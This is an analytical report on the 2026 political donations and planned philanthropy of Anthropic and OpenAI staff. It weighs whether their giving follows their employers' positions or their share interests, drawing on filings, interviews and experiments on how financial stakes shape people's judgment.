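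The Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026) reported that Wiener's opponent conceded the day after the November election. Rutinel will also be new to Congress, while Foushee already held her seat. We can learn little from the results about the effect of the staff's direct gifts, because super PACs spent far more on the same races. Public First Action and its affiliates, which back stricter AI rules, spent $15 million supporting Bores, who lost, according to *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV Profit. One of those affiliates spent more than $1.6 million to help Foushee in her primary, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil*.

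Anthropic employees gave most of their political money to super PACs. Transformer's tracker recorded $5.29 million in gifts from them by mid-October, and 78% of that came from seven people's gifts to super PACs. Dario Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, an affiliate of Public First Action, and Peter Lofgren, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, gave $999,900. Four colleagues, including Jan Leike, added about $1.2 million. Daniel Ziegler, a machine learning researcher, gave $790,000 to Dream NYC, which supported Bores. Much of Public First's money also reached Bores's race. The super PAC raised about $3.4 million between April and June and sent $3.3 million to its Democratic affiliate, Jobs and Democracy PAC, which spent heavily on him.

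Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, found 45 Anthropic employees among Bores's direct donors and 34 among Wiener's in filings up to June 2026. Each group is less than 1% of the 5,300 people who worked at Anthropic by September. Mission Local describes Anthropic's workers and executives as "walking in lockstep", but the filings are evidence of this only for the few who gave. These donors may still matter a great deal to future philanthropy, because if most of Bores's 45 joined early, they would be around 5% of the small group that probably holds most of the pledged stock.

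Another $360,074 went to AnthroPAC, the company's own committee. That is a little over half as much as the four candidates raised. Employees fund the committee, giving up to $5,000 each, and it picks the candidates. Giving to it is the most direct way in the filings for employees to defer to their employer's political judgment.

Co-founder Tom Brown, by contrast, gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, and $5,300 to Marsha Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee, according to Shultz (2026), *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes*. Shultz, whose newsletter is openly hostile to these causes, connects the gifts to Anthropic's efforts to win over the Trump administration. Blackburn has a record on technology regulation, and Birnbaum's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* reported that Public First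 Action also advertised for her. The much larger gift to the Senate Leadership Fund has no obvious link to AI safety. It doesn't appear in Transformer's tracker, which follows recipients connected with AI policy and so can't show how staff divide their political giving between AI and other causes.

Employees of Google, which also trains frontier models, provide a rough comparison. The four candidates received 86% of the money that Anthropic staff gave directly to candidates in the tracker. The equivalent figure for Google staff, calculated from Transformer's separate page on their gifts, is 71%. Some of Google staff's other donations went to candidates whom Anthropic staff also supported, including Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan. Mission Local found a $250,000 gift to Public First from Kate Woolverton, an engineer at Google DeepMind. Anthropic's donors give far more for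 the size of their company, but they aren't unusual in whom they support.

### Greg Brockman and Leading the Future

The largest political gifts from anyone at either lab came from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. In August 2025, the super PAC Leading the Future announced commitments of $50 million from the couple and $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Schleifer and Tan (2025), in *Rise of AI lobby in Silicon Valley*. The Brockmans gave $25 million and later dropped the rest of their commitment. Each of them also gave $12.5 million in September 2025 to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, according to The Independent's *Trump-affiliated super PAC saw lots of first-time donors giving $1m*. Their political gifts therefore totaled $50 million.

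Leading the Future (2025) says it backs candidates who support a "smart, clear, and consistent national regulatory framework for AI". Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that it also opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Together, these aims mean light federal rules instead of a different law in each state. The group spent at least $54 million on the midterms, and 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed won, many of them in safe seats. About $8 million went toward defeating Bores. Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* reports that an early advertisement claimed he would let bureaucrats "crush innovation".

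Brockman presents the gifts as an extension of OpenAI's mission to make advanced AI benefit humanity. Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics* reports that he told WIRED this mission is "bigger than companies" and that he wants to help politicians who support AI even though it is unpopular. His largest earlier political gift was $5,400, to Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign. OpenAI says the couple gave in a personal capacity.

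Other OpenAI employees funded the opposite side. Mission Local found these gifts in filings up to June 2026:

- $205,000 from two employees to Guardrails Alliance, a group formed to oppose Leading the Future;
- $200,000 from Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, a member of technical staff, to Dream NYC;
- $93,000 from 17 employees to Wiener;
- $86,000 from 16 employees to Bores.

These donations total $584,000, about 2% of what the Brockmans gave Leading the Future. Mission Local found no employee who gave nearly as much to Brockman's side as he did. Transformer noted that many of OpenAI's largest donors appear to work on AI safety, so they may not represent their colleagues. Zhao Li, who studies corporate political activity at New York University, told Mission Local that OpenAI's employees "are not blindly following what their employers are doing". She pointed out that their skills are hard to replace,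 which gives them power in the labor market. If she is right, they have less reason than most donors to fear displeasing a manager.

Staff objections seem to have had more effect than staff money. In September 2026, Brockman wrote in an internal message that Leading the Future "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become a distraction, and that he and his wife did not plan to give more. Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* quotes the message, which the *New York Times* obtained. Bloomberg attributes the reversal to massive pushback from OpenAI employees after the Bores race. The withheld $25 million is more than 40 times what those employees had given to the other side. But progressive politicians were also pressing Democrats to refuse the group's money, and Representative Greg Casar credited that campaign with Brockman's retreat.

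### What the companies did themselves

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded the group to counter Leading the Future, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*. The group had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, when Scripps News published *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

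Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that Anthropic had forbidden spending its first $20 million on election advertising, although most early coverage had assumed that was its purpose. The company attached a similar condition to its second gift. Amodei and his employees therefore paid for campaigning that the company's own donations could not fund.

The condition doesn't fully separate Anthropic's money from elections. A 501(c)(4) group can't have politics as its primary activity, which lawyers usually take to mean that politics must stay below half of its spending. Each Anthropic dollar spent on public education therefore lets Public First Action spend more of other donors' money on candidates. The group says it and its affiliates spent more than $63 million on the midterms, and 10 of the 17 congressional candidates they backed won.

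Anthropic also gave $900,000 directly to California Democratic committees and voter-turnout efforts shortly before the election, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Anthropic’s $900,000 California Democrats donation explained* (2026).

OpenAI has not given corporate money to such groups. Gold (2026) reported in *Why OpenAI says it isn't spending on Super PACs* that Chris Lehane, the company's global affairs chief, told staff in February 2026 that it would not fund PACs or 501(c)(4) groups because it wants to control its own political spending. The company did lobby against state AI safety rules, and its leaders publicly opposed SB 1047, Wiener's first and stricter AI bill. By October 2026, OpenAI executives were calling more loudly for federal safety rules. This was partly a shift in emphasis, since they had objected to state laws in particular, but it makes Brockman's support for a group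 that resists strict rules harder to reconcile with the company's public position.

### Position and interest compared

The table compares each set of gifts with what the donor's employer says it wants and with what would probably make the employer more valuable.

| Gift | Employer's stated position | Employer's commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff to the four candidates and Public First | Agrees | Disputed |
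| Tom Brown to the Senate Leadership Fund | No stated preference between parties | May help relations with Republicans |
| The Brockmans to Leading the Future | Agrees on state laws, fits poorly with calls for strong federal rules | Agrees |
| The Brockmans to MAGA Inc. | No stated preference between parties | Probably agrees, since Trump has eased rules on AI |
| OpenAI staff to Bores, Wiener and the groups backing Bores | Conflicts on state laws | Probably conflicts |

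The Brockmans' gift to Leading the Future is the most straightforward case. Reuters notes that federal requirements could reduce the industry's profits by delaying new models or forcing changes to products, and Leading the Future opposes candidates who want demanding rules. Brockman may sincerely believe that light regulation is best for humanity, but his gifts don't show whether he does, because a purely self-interested owner of OpenAI stock would also have wanted light regulation. The only commercial downside was the damage to OpenAI's reputation and staff relations, and he stopped giving when that damage grew.

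The OpenAI employees' gifts are much better evidence of independence from their employer. The gifts helped candidates whose laws OpenAI had resisted, and some of the employees gave money to oppose a campaign that OpenAI's president was funding.

Anthropic employees have made political donations that match their employer's position on nearly every point. Anthropic was the only major AI company to back SB 53 openly, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei backs President Trump on AI policy*. Anthropic (2026) now calls for more than that law requires, including independent evaluation and government power to slow or block the release of dangerous models. People disagree about whether such laws help or hurt its business.

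### A cost accepted on principle, or a burden on rivals

In 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Regulatory capture* means bending regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. On this view, Anthropic wants rules that it can meet more cheaply than its competitors can, and an employee who donates to help pass them is protecting the value of her shares.

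The state laws provide little support for this accusation as it applies to small companies, because startups are exempt. SB 53 applies its main burdens to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it, covered those with more than $100 million. The rules could still hurt OpenAI, Google and other large rivals more than Anthropic if Anthropic already does most of what the laws require. The RAISE Act, for example, requires companies to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents, which is less work for a company that already does both.

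The capture argument is stronger for export controls. Anthropic wants tighter limits on sales of advanced chips to China, which would slow its Chinese competitors without restricting its own research. Defending Our Values, Public First Action's Republican affiliate, ran ads for Senator Pete Ricketts because he supports these controls. Leike gave that committee $100,000 and Lofgren $5,000. They may have had other reasons, since they also supported candidates who want to regulate American labs, but export controls suit Anthropic's shareholders very well.

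Anthropic has also taken positions that put its business at risk. In 2025 it angered White House officials by lobbying against a federal bill to block state AI laws, according to *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025). The government was a valuable potential customer (Anthropic later won a $200 million defense contract), so a company concerned only with revenue had good reason to stay quiet. If the government had the power to block model releases, it could also block Anthropic's first, because the company often has one of the most capable models. But a reputation for caution may attract customers and researchers, which would offset some of the risk.

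The best evidence about individual donors comes from people who don't own Anthropic stock. If these laws mainly helped Anthropic beat its rivals, the OpenAI employees who gave to Bores and Wiener were helping to lower the value of their own shares. Some of them may own stock in both companies, but that is unlikely to explain all the gifts. Employees of nonprofits such as Redwood Research, 80,000 Hours and the Alignment Research Center gave to the same two candidates. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave $500,000 to Public First Action's super PACs.

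Many of these donors seem to have taken advice from LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. When Bores and Wiener announced their campaigns in October 2025, writers there posted long appeals for donations. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reports that many commenters replied that they were giving each candidate the $7,000 maximum. An Anthropic employee who followed this advice would have given to the candidates her employer liked, even if her employer had not influenced her.

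The two labs' donors gave similarly even though their employers took opposite sides on state laws, which counts against financial interest as the main explanation. Selection could still explain the similarity. Both labs have hired from the community around LessWrong and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, so people with the same views could have ended up at both companies. Leike worked at both. The similarity also doesn't show that experience at a frontier lab changed anyone's mind, because nonprofit staff without that experience made the same choices.

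The sums are also too small to show how much these donors would sacrifice. If the Anthropic co-founders own equal stakes, each held shares worth about $21 billion in late November 2026, and Amodei's $1 million is about 0.005% of that. An engineer with $10 million in stock would lose $100,000 if a new law reduced its value by 1%, but her $7,000 donation barely changes the chance that the law passes. She can follow her conscience, or her friends, when she gives, with almost no risk to her wealth. She might be more careful with a gift large enough to decide the outcome.

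### Campaigns to halt or cap development

None of the 12 recipients in Transformer's tally for Anthropic staff is a group that campaigns to halt or cap AI development, such as PauseAI or Evitable. This is weak evidence that lab donors avoid such groups, because the tally covers election spending and these groups work mainly through protest, persuasion and lobbying. They can also keep their donors' names private.

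Outside funders may be just as reluctant to fund pause advocacy, which would leave little or no difference between the two groups to measure. PauseAI US executive director Holly Elmore has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organization "because they serve Anthropic's interests". She is not a neutral source, since her organization wants the money, and a funder could also decline because it doubts that a pause is achievable or wise.

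The policy closest to PauseAI's proposed halt that lab donors have visibly supported is a conditional stop. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, proposed letting governments block the release of systems that fail safety standards, according to Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*. His proposal would let a lab continue once its model passed, whereas PauseAI's halt would apply even if no test had found a model dangerous. Anthropic employees can fund candidates who favor a conditional stop without disagreeing with Amodei. No disclosed gift from Anthropic staff clearly supports PauseAI's halt, so the filings don't show what these donors do when their views are stricter than their employer's.

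## What lab staff say about their giving and their views

Interviews, pledges and public statements cover money that lab staff haven't given yet and opinions that don't appear in any filing. But they commit the speaker to much less than a gift does, and a founder who promises billions can still change his mind. Reporters also hear mostly from employees who are willing to discuss their finances.

### The founders' reasons for giving

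When Dario Amodei publicized the founders' pledge in January 2026, he connected it to inequality rather than AI safety. In a letter reported by Fortune (2026), he warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" and pointed out that Elon Musk was already richer than John D. Rockefeller at the height of the Gilded Age. Any large gift reduces the giver's wealth, so this reason applies equally to any cause. In June, Daniela Amodei said that philanthropy was part of how the co-founders believed the company should be run (Fortune, 2026), which doesn't indicate a preferred cause either. The choice of recipients was still open in November.

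Dario Amodei's older statements about giving are more specific. In 2010, while a student, he signed a pledge to give at least 10% of his income to fight poverty in developing countries. He has also publicly explained why he directed $10,000 to VillageReach, which improves access to vaccines, according to Infobae's *Estudiantes prometieron en 2009 donar el 10% de sueldo* (2026). He made the pledge 11 years before Anthropic existed, so its equity can't explain his interest in giving. But that interest was in global health, so it is weak evidence of which kinds of safety research he would fund.

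US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has made the most specific prediction about a founder's next gift. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that he told CNBC at least one Anthropic co-founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a children's savings program. Such a gift would be unrelated to AI safety, though it might please an administration that Anthropic has often annoyed.

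### Who signed the 10% pledge

Amodei signed the pledge of Giving What We Can, an organization that grew out of a 2009 meeting of 23 people in Oxford and was one of the starting points of effective altruism. The pledge now has nearly 11,500 signers. Since 2014 signers have promised to improve the lives of others rather than to fight poverty in particular, so they can support animal welfare or AI safety.

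The *Financial Times* counted more than 60 current and former Anthropic employees among the signers, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*. The *Wall Street Journal* counted at least 50, according to Infobae. In March 2026, before either count, Transformer guessed that dozens or even hundreds of employees had signed.

Even if all 60 known signers still worked at Anthropic, they would be only about 1% of its 5,300 employees. Around half the staff take part in the company's equity donation program, so most of the people planning to donate shares are not among them. The other donors' views on effective altruism and AI safety charities could be quite different.

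The signers matter much more if we count dollars. Dario Amodei, Tom Brown and Jack Clark, three of the seven co-founders, have signed. If the seven hold equal stakes, these three have promised to give away about $51 billion of stock at the 23 November closing price, more than twice the estimated total for all staff pledges before the match. Employees who signed early in their careers may also have joined Anthropic early, when it granted shares at much lower prices.

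Signing the pledge doesn't reliably indicate agreement with Anthropic. Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026) lists Amanda Askell, who wrote the principles for Claude's behavior, and Evan Hubinger, whose grants went to both empirical and theoretical projects. It also lists Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly warned that AI could kill everyone.

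Other ties to effective altruism are easier to find at Anthropic than at its competitors. Transformer found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined. Three of them were recruiters, so at least part of the company's interest was in hiring. There is less evidence about OpenAI. According to Gizmodo, the *Financial Times* reported that the movement has well-placed adherents there too, but we can't tell from that how many there are or what they plan to fund.

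People may also be reluctant to admit a connection to effective altruism. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* reports that Amodei says he isn't part of the movement, although his brother-in-law and former roommate, Holden Karnofsky, helped start it. Many Trump officials think the movement spreads exaggerated fears about AI. An executive whose company needs the government's goodwill has a reason to distance himself from the movement, whatever he thinks of its ideas. Public statements therefore probably understate its influence on where the money goes.

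### Forecasts of where the money will go

TechCrunch interviewed Anthropic employees and institutions in November 2026 and concluded that the donors' money would probably go to AI safety research and groups associated with effective altruism, according to UA.News. Takvim adds that some staff have invited charities to the San Francisco office to help them decide where to give, and that animal welfare is one of their main interests. Neither account gives percentages.

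Outsiders have made more detailed guesses about which AI safety work lab staff will fund. In a comment on Jeff Kaufman's *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (December 2025), a user called Davidmanheim predicted that an Anthropic IPO probably wouldn't help PauseAI, but that people who value interpretability should expect "an influx of funding soon". He thought it might therefore be more useful to train people for interpretability work than to fund more of the work itself.

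Transformer made a similar forecast in March 2026. It expected staff to favor alignment research, "pragmatic governance frameworks" and evaluations that feed into Anthropic's safety policy, and to give little to PauseAI, Evitable and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It also expected them to avoid groups that campaign for less regulation, such as the Abundance Institute. This suggests that they would follow Anthropic's stated position even where looser rules might make their shares more valuable.

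These forecasts are guesses about people whose plans are mostly private. Their agreement adds less confidence than it seems to, because the forecasters rely on many of the same clues: the founders' history with effective altruism, the company's published policies and the views of a few prominent employees. None of the forecasters had a record of large gifts to check against.

Some of their assumptions are already doubtful. Transformer cites METR as an example of the independent reviewers that Anthropic's policy calls for, but METR's funding rules exclude some of these donors. If other evaluators adopt similar rules, the donors will have to fund something else, even if they would prefer to fund evaluators. Anthropic has also changed its position since March and now supports slowing the development of the most capable models, so an employee who funds a campaign for a slowdown may be agreeing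 with her employer.

Many donors may also let someone else choose where their money goes. Kat Rosqueta, who runs a philanthropy center at the University of Pennsylvania, told Transformer that people who have worked hard in one part of the tech industry usually haven't had time to study the problems charities work on. Coefficient Giving offers funds that outside donors can join and seeks people who want to give more than $250,000 a year. Longview Philanthropy and the Astralis Foundation offer similar services. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told KSL that his relationships with philanthropic advisers may matter more than the few he has with Anthropic employees.

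If lab donors let Coefficient Giving choose their grants, their giving will resemble Coefficient's. A comparison with other large safety funders would then show almost no lean toward their employers' approach, even if the employees chose Coefficient because they trusted it to support the kind of work their employer recommends. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, says he doesn't expect it to be overwhelmingly dominant. Coefficient has also called for more safety funders, acknowledging that it controls a large share of the field's money and has blind spots.

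The share of donations that goes to AI safety could matter more than the choice among safety agendas. At the closing price of 23 November, staff pledges and the match were worth about $69 billion. AI safety would receive about $3.5 billion if its share were 5%, and about $21 billion if it were 30%. KSL says that Coefficient Giving has directed a little more than $8 billion to all its causes since 2014. With $21 billion, the donors could fund every safety agenda generously and still strongly favor one.

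Charities for other causes expect a large part of the money. Peter Singer, the philosopher whose writing inspired much of effective altruism, called the wave of AI wealth a "once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty. Shorb expects "quite a bit" of new support for animals. Woo reported in *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* that philanthropies for unusual causes were already talking to potential donors. These people know the donors better than most observers, but they have a reason to sound hopeful.

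The largest dollar forecasts give almost no information about which causes donors would support. Nan Ransohoff, an executive at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that the wealth of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. As KSL notes, the estimate is rough arithmetic from company valuations. It would fall with share prices, and it measures what people intend to give rather than what charities receive.

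Forecasts like these could change the lean they predict. Kaufman asked readers to imagine a charity that expects $1 million from other donors this year and $10 million next year. An extra $100,000 would make up about 9% of this year's budget but only 1% of next year's, so he argued for giving sooner. By the same reasoning, outside donors should avoid causes that lab staff will soon fund. If outsiders move their money from interpretability to PauseAI because they believe Davidmanheim's forecast, lab donors' measured lean toward interpretability will rise, even if none of them has changed plans.

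The money may also arrive late or never. David Callahan, editor of the news site Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people often give modestly at first because they are busy, though he thinks the founders will eventually keep their promises. The philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of effective altruism, warned of "value drift", in which people become less generous or adopt different priorities as their lives change. Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later imprisoned for fraud, had also signed the 10% pledge. The Stanford philosopher Leif Wenar also criticizes the movement but expects Anthropic staff to mostly honor their pledges.

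### Views that match the employer's

Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and led the February 2026 revision of its safety policy, argued on LessWrong for helping "companies do more and more risk-reducing things that don't slow them down". The same post mentioned his colleagues as possible donors to outside reviewers. A donor who followed his argument would fund control methods, better evaluations and security, and would give little to campaigns to halt AI development.

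Critics who hear that this view suits Anthropic's shareholders can fairly ask whether Karnofsky would hold it if he weren't a shareholder. He might, because companies more readily adopt measures that burden them little, and companies racing each other may refuse any others. His writing from before he joined Anthropic could show whether he changed his mind, but it wouldn't settle the question, because his wife co-founded the company in 2021 and he had a financial interest in it long before he worked there.

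Anthropic may also select for employees who say they would put safety before money. The company reportedly asks job candidates how they would feel if it abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero (Fortune, 2026). One candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous workplace forum, that they had answered honestly and wouldn't be happy about it. Amodei has reportedly worried that the company's enormous financial rewards will make it harder to keep people who are committed to its mission.

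If the interview question about accepting a loss on shares screens candidates well, Anthropic's staff will be less influenced by their equity than ordinary shareholders are. But candidates can guess which answer the interviewer wants, and they can easily say they would accept a loss on shares they don't own yet. Candidates who answer the question in 2026 will also own little of the stock pledged so far, since most of it probably belongs to people who joined before mid-2024.

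More than 1,100 people signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement in favor of slower and more coordinated AI development. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it too, which makes the signatures weaker evidence of what lab staff believe than if the companies had opposed it. An employee could have signed out of conviction, to please her manager or because the rest of her team was signing, and the list doesn't show which. Someone who publicly called for a slowdown while her company opposed one took a bigger risk.

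An anonymous survey of people in similar jobs at labs and nonprofits would remove some of that pressure, since managers couldn't see who gave which answer. It would need to ask about specific choices, such as how to divide a fixed sum between interpretability, theory and advocacy for a halt. A difference between the two groups could still reflect views they already held when they were hired, unless the survey also reached people before they took their jobs.

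### Staff who broke with their employer

Coxon gave up Anthropic stock when he resigned after four months. He told Axios' *Scoop* that employees must stay for six months before any of their stock vests, so if he had waited two more months, he could have left with some shares and given the same warning. He said that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

That remark answers critics who think the labs' warnings about AI are a kind of advertising, because a product powerful enough to end humanity sounds like a good investment. If they are right, an employee who warns of extinction raises the value of her shares, but she lowers it if investors expect such warnings to bring strict regulation. Coxon left Anthropic before his stock vested, so he has no such stake there, but he still owns equity in OpenAI, where he used to work.

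His criticism was narrower than many of the headlines suggested. He said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that pressure to race would eventually make it cut corners. He also thought some people there had an "excessive paranoia" of OpenAI and China that helped them justify pushing ahead. At least one employee, then, valued speaking freely above his unvested stock. But he had been there only four months, so his case is a poor guide to what an early employee with $50 million in shares would do.

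Daniel Kokotajlo risked a larger part of his wealth when he left OpenAI in April 2024. The company asked him to sign an exit agreement that barred him from criticizing it. He refused, though he understood that this could cost him his vested equity, which he said made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After the terms became public that May, OpenAI said it would not take back vested equity, and it released former employees from most of these agreements.

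Kokotajlo therefore never lost the money, but he couldn't have counted on that when he decided. His case also makes the earlier silence of OpenAI's former staff hard to interpret, because anyone who had signed the agreement could have disagreed strongly with the company and still said nothing. Anthropic staff will soon be in a stronger position than he was. Once the lock-up ends, they can sell their vested shares on the stock market without needing the company to arrange a sale. Those who still work there will have to weigh criticizing the company publicly against the risk to their jobs and unvested stock.

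In April 2025 Kokotajlo and 11 other former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. They opposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business, arguing that this control was essential to OpenAI's mission. Investors had made part of a large funding round depend on the restructuring, so any signer who still owned OpenAI equity was arguing against their own financial interest. The next month OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. State attorneys general had also been pressing the company, so the brief's effect is unclear.

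Two of the signers, Girish Sastry and Richard Ngo, also appear in the grant records. Both had publicly opposed their former employer on a question worth billions of dollars to it, yet none of their recorded grants funded a campaign against OpenAI or for a halt to AI development. A reader could not tell from their grants alone that they had opposed the company.

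## Experiments and surveys on financial stakes and political views

A lean toward the employer's approach has four likely causes: selection, learning on the job, the influence of colleagues, and owning the shares. Colleagues can change someone's views without new evidence, because it is hard to disagree for years with people you like.

Other funders need to know why lab staff favor interpretability. They should consider copying the staff if the preference comes from what the staff learned at work, but discount their advice if it comes from owning shares. Selection and friendly colleagues give no strong reason to do either.

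The most relevant research on these causes looked at other people, including technology founders, Israeli voters, and students who bargained or gave advice for money.

### Views that people bring with them

The main evidence for selection comes from *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2019). For the paper, David Broockman, Greg Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra surveyed more than 600 technology founders and executives and compared them with campaign donors, the general public and university students.

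The founders tended to support redistribution, liberal social policies, free trade and immigration, but opposed much regulation of business. Few other wealthy Americans hold this combination of views. Self-interest could explain the founders' dislike of regulation, but not their support for taxing people like themselves. Computer science students, who had no companies to protect, also resembled the founders more than biology students did. The researchers concluded that the founders' distinctive views come at least partly from *predispositions*, the values people hold before they enter the industry.

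This is good evidence that an industry can attract people with unusual politics. It is weaker evidence against financial motives, because a computer science student may already expect to get rich in technology. The surveys also didn't follow the same people from college into business, so they can't show how much anyone's views changed.

The Anthropic employees who gave to Alex Bores and Scott Wiener supported more regulation of their own industry, which doesn't fit the founders' profile. If selection explains their gifts, it probably depended on something more specific than choosing a career in technology, such as a concern about AI risk that led them to Anthropic in particular.

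### An experiment that gave voters shares

Measuring how shares affect their owners' political views is hard because people choose what to invest in. Jha and Shayo (2019), in *Valuing Peace*, avoided this problem by assigning investments at random. About six weeks before Israel's March 2015 election, they offered 1,036 of 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters a small portfolio, or a voucher to buy one, and kept the other 309 as a control group.

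Each portfolio was worth about $50 or $100 and tracked a stock index, a bank or a telecom company, usually Israeli or Palestinian. Participants could trade up to 10% of their holdings each week. If they made no decision, they lost that 10%, so they had a reason to watch the price.

The parties disagreed mainly over peace talks with the Palestinians, which the left wanted to restart and the right distrusted. The researchers asked about politics in separate surveys so that participants wouldn't connect their votes with the investments. This seems to have worked. When the researchers asked what the study could teach them, only one participant mentioned the election, and seven mentioned politics in some other way.

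The investments moved votes to the left. In the control group, 24.8% voted for left-wing parties and 35.8% for right-wing parties, compared with 30.9% and 31.2% of the people who had been offered assets. After adjustment for earlier votes and personal characteristics, the left's gain was still about 6 percentage points. The right's loss was 4.4 points and less certain, since chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time. Among the 943 participants reached a year later, the asset group was still about 5 points more likely to favor the left.

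Participants who held stock on election day had a financial reason to vote for the left, because share prices in the region tend to rise when peace looks more likely. To test this motive, Jha and Shayo cashed out a third of the asset group the weekend before the vote. These people moved about twice as far left as those who still held assets, though they should have voted more like the control group if self-interest were the cause. The shifts were 0.077 and 0.038, on a scale that counts a vote for the right as 0, the center as 0.5 and the left as 1. The $50 portfolios also had almost as much effect as the $100 ones.

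Learning fits the results better. The asset group became more likely to think a peace agreement would help Israel's economy, but no more likely to think it would help their own finances. They read more financial news and knew more about the stock market's recent performance, though they knew no more about politics. Changes in how much weight they gave to economic issues and in how they expected peace to affect the economy explained only about 30% of their increased support for peace initiatives.

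The early cash-out ruled out self-interest as a motive in this experiment, but self-interest was unlikely to have mattered much anyway. During the trading period, a one-point gain for the right in the polls went with a fall of about 1.6% in the Israeli stocks. That would cost the owner of a $100 portfolio $1.60, and no single vote could move the national result by a point.

Still, the result suggests that owning an asset can change what people sincerely believe about public policy, perhaps by changing what they pay attention to. Lab donors who think only greed could bias them may therefore be wrong. An Anthropic engineer who checks the share price every morning may start to notice how each proposed law would affect the company. She could come to believe that stricter laws are bad for everyone, and might still believe it after selling her shares.

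Several results of the experiment suggest that lab staff would react less than the Israeli voters did. The effect on votes was close to zero among residents of Jerusalem and the West Bank settlements and weak among religious voters, whose party loyalties were strong. It tended to be larger among people who hadn't traded stocks recently. Many lab staff have firm views about AI and already follow their company closely, so owning its shares may not make them much more attentive to it.

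But people whose assets performed better also shifted their votes more, and few assets have performed as well as Anthropic's stock. Protos reports that investors paid the equivalent of $5.61 a share in March 2025. The IPO price 20 months later was $83.

The effect may also depend on which asset people own. Jha and Shayo chose broad indexes, banks and telecom companies, and would have expected a weaker effect from large stakes in companies that benefit from conflict. Similarly, someone who owns an index fund has reason to care whether AI damages the wider economy, while someone whose wealth is nearly all in one lab has more reason to care whether that lab keeps growing.

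### How a role changes people's judgment

Bargaining experiments show a more direct way for interests to affect honest opinions. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995), pairs of students played the two sides of a real lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Both students read the same evidence, privately guessed what a judge had awarded, and then tried to settle before legal costs used up their money. An accurate guess earned a bonus, so neither had a reason to exaggerate.

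In some pairs, the students learned their roles before reading the evidence. The motorcyclists' guesses were about $18,600 higher than the drivers', and 28% of these pairs failed to settle. The other pairs learned their roles only after reading the evidence. The gap between their guesses was about $6,900, and only 6% failed to settle. Both groups had the same financial interests when they bargained, so much of the bias must have come from reading the evidence with a side to defend. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) reviewed several of these experiments in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* and also concluded that people weigh information selectively in their own favor.

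The order of events could matter for lab donors too. A donor who studied AI safety for years before owning any Anthropic stock is like the students who read the evidence first. A donor who joined with no opinion and learned about the subject at the company, while her shares rose, is like the students who knew their roles from the start. We might therefore trust the first donor's judgment more, even if she owns far more stock. But she would still have to interpret new evidence after joining, and her early opinions are less useful because the field changes every few months.

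In a later experiment, the same team reduced the bias by asking some of the students to list the weaknesses in their own case before they negotiated (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1998). Of those pairs, 4% failed to settle, compared with 35% of the pairs who skipped this step. Many AI safety researchers habitually argue against their own position, which might protect them somewhat. But the exercise works only if they take the opposing arguments seriously, and researchers whose colleagues all agree with them may not hear the best ones.

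Babcock and Loewenstein also describe a study of pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Each side named the neighboring districts it considered comparable, and the unions chose better-paying districts than the boards did. This result is consistent with the laboratory findings but harder to interpret, because either side could have been bluffing, whereas the students in the laboratory had a financial reason to give their honest best guess.

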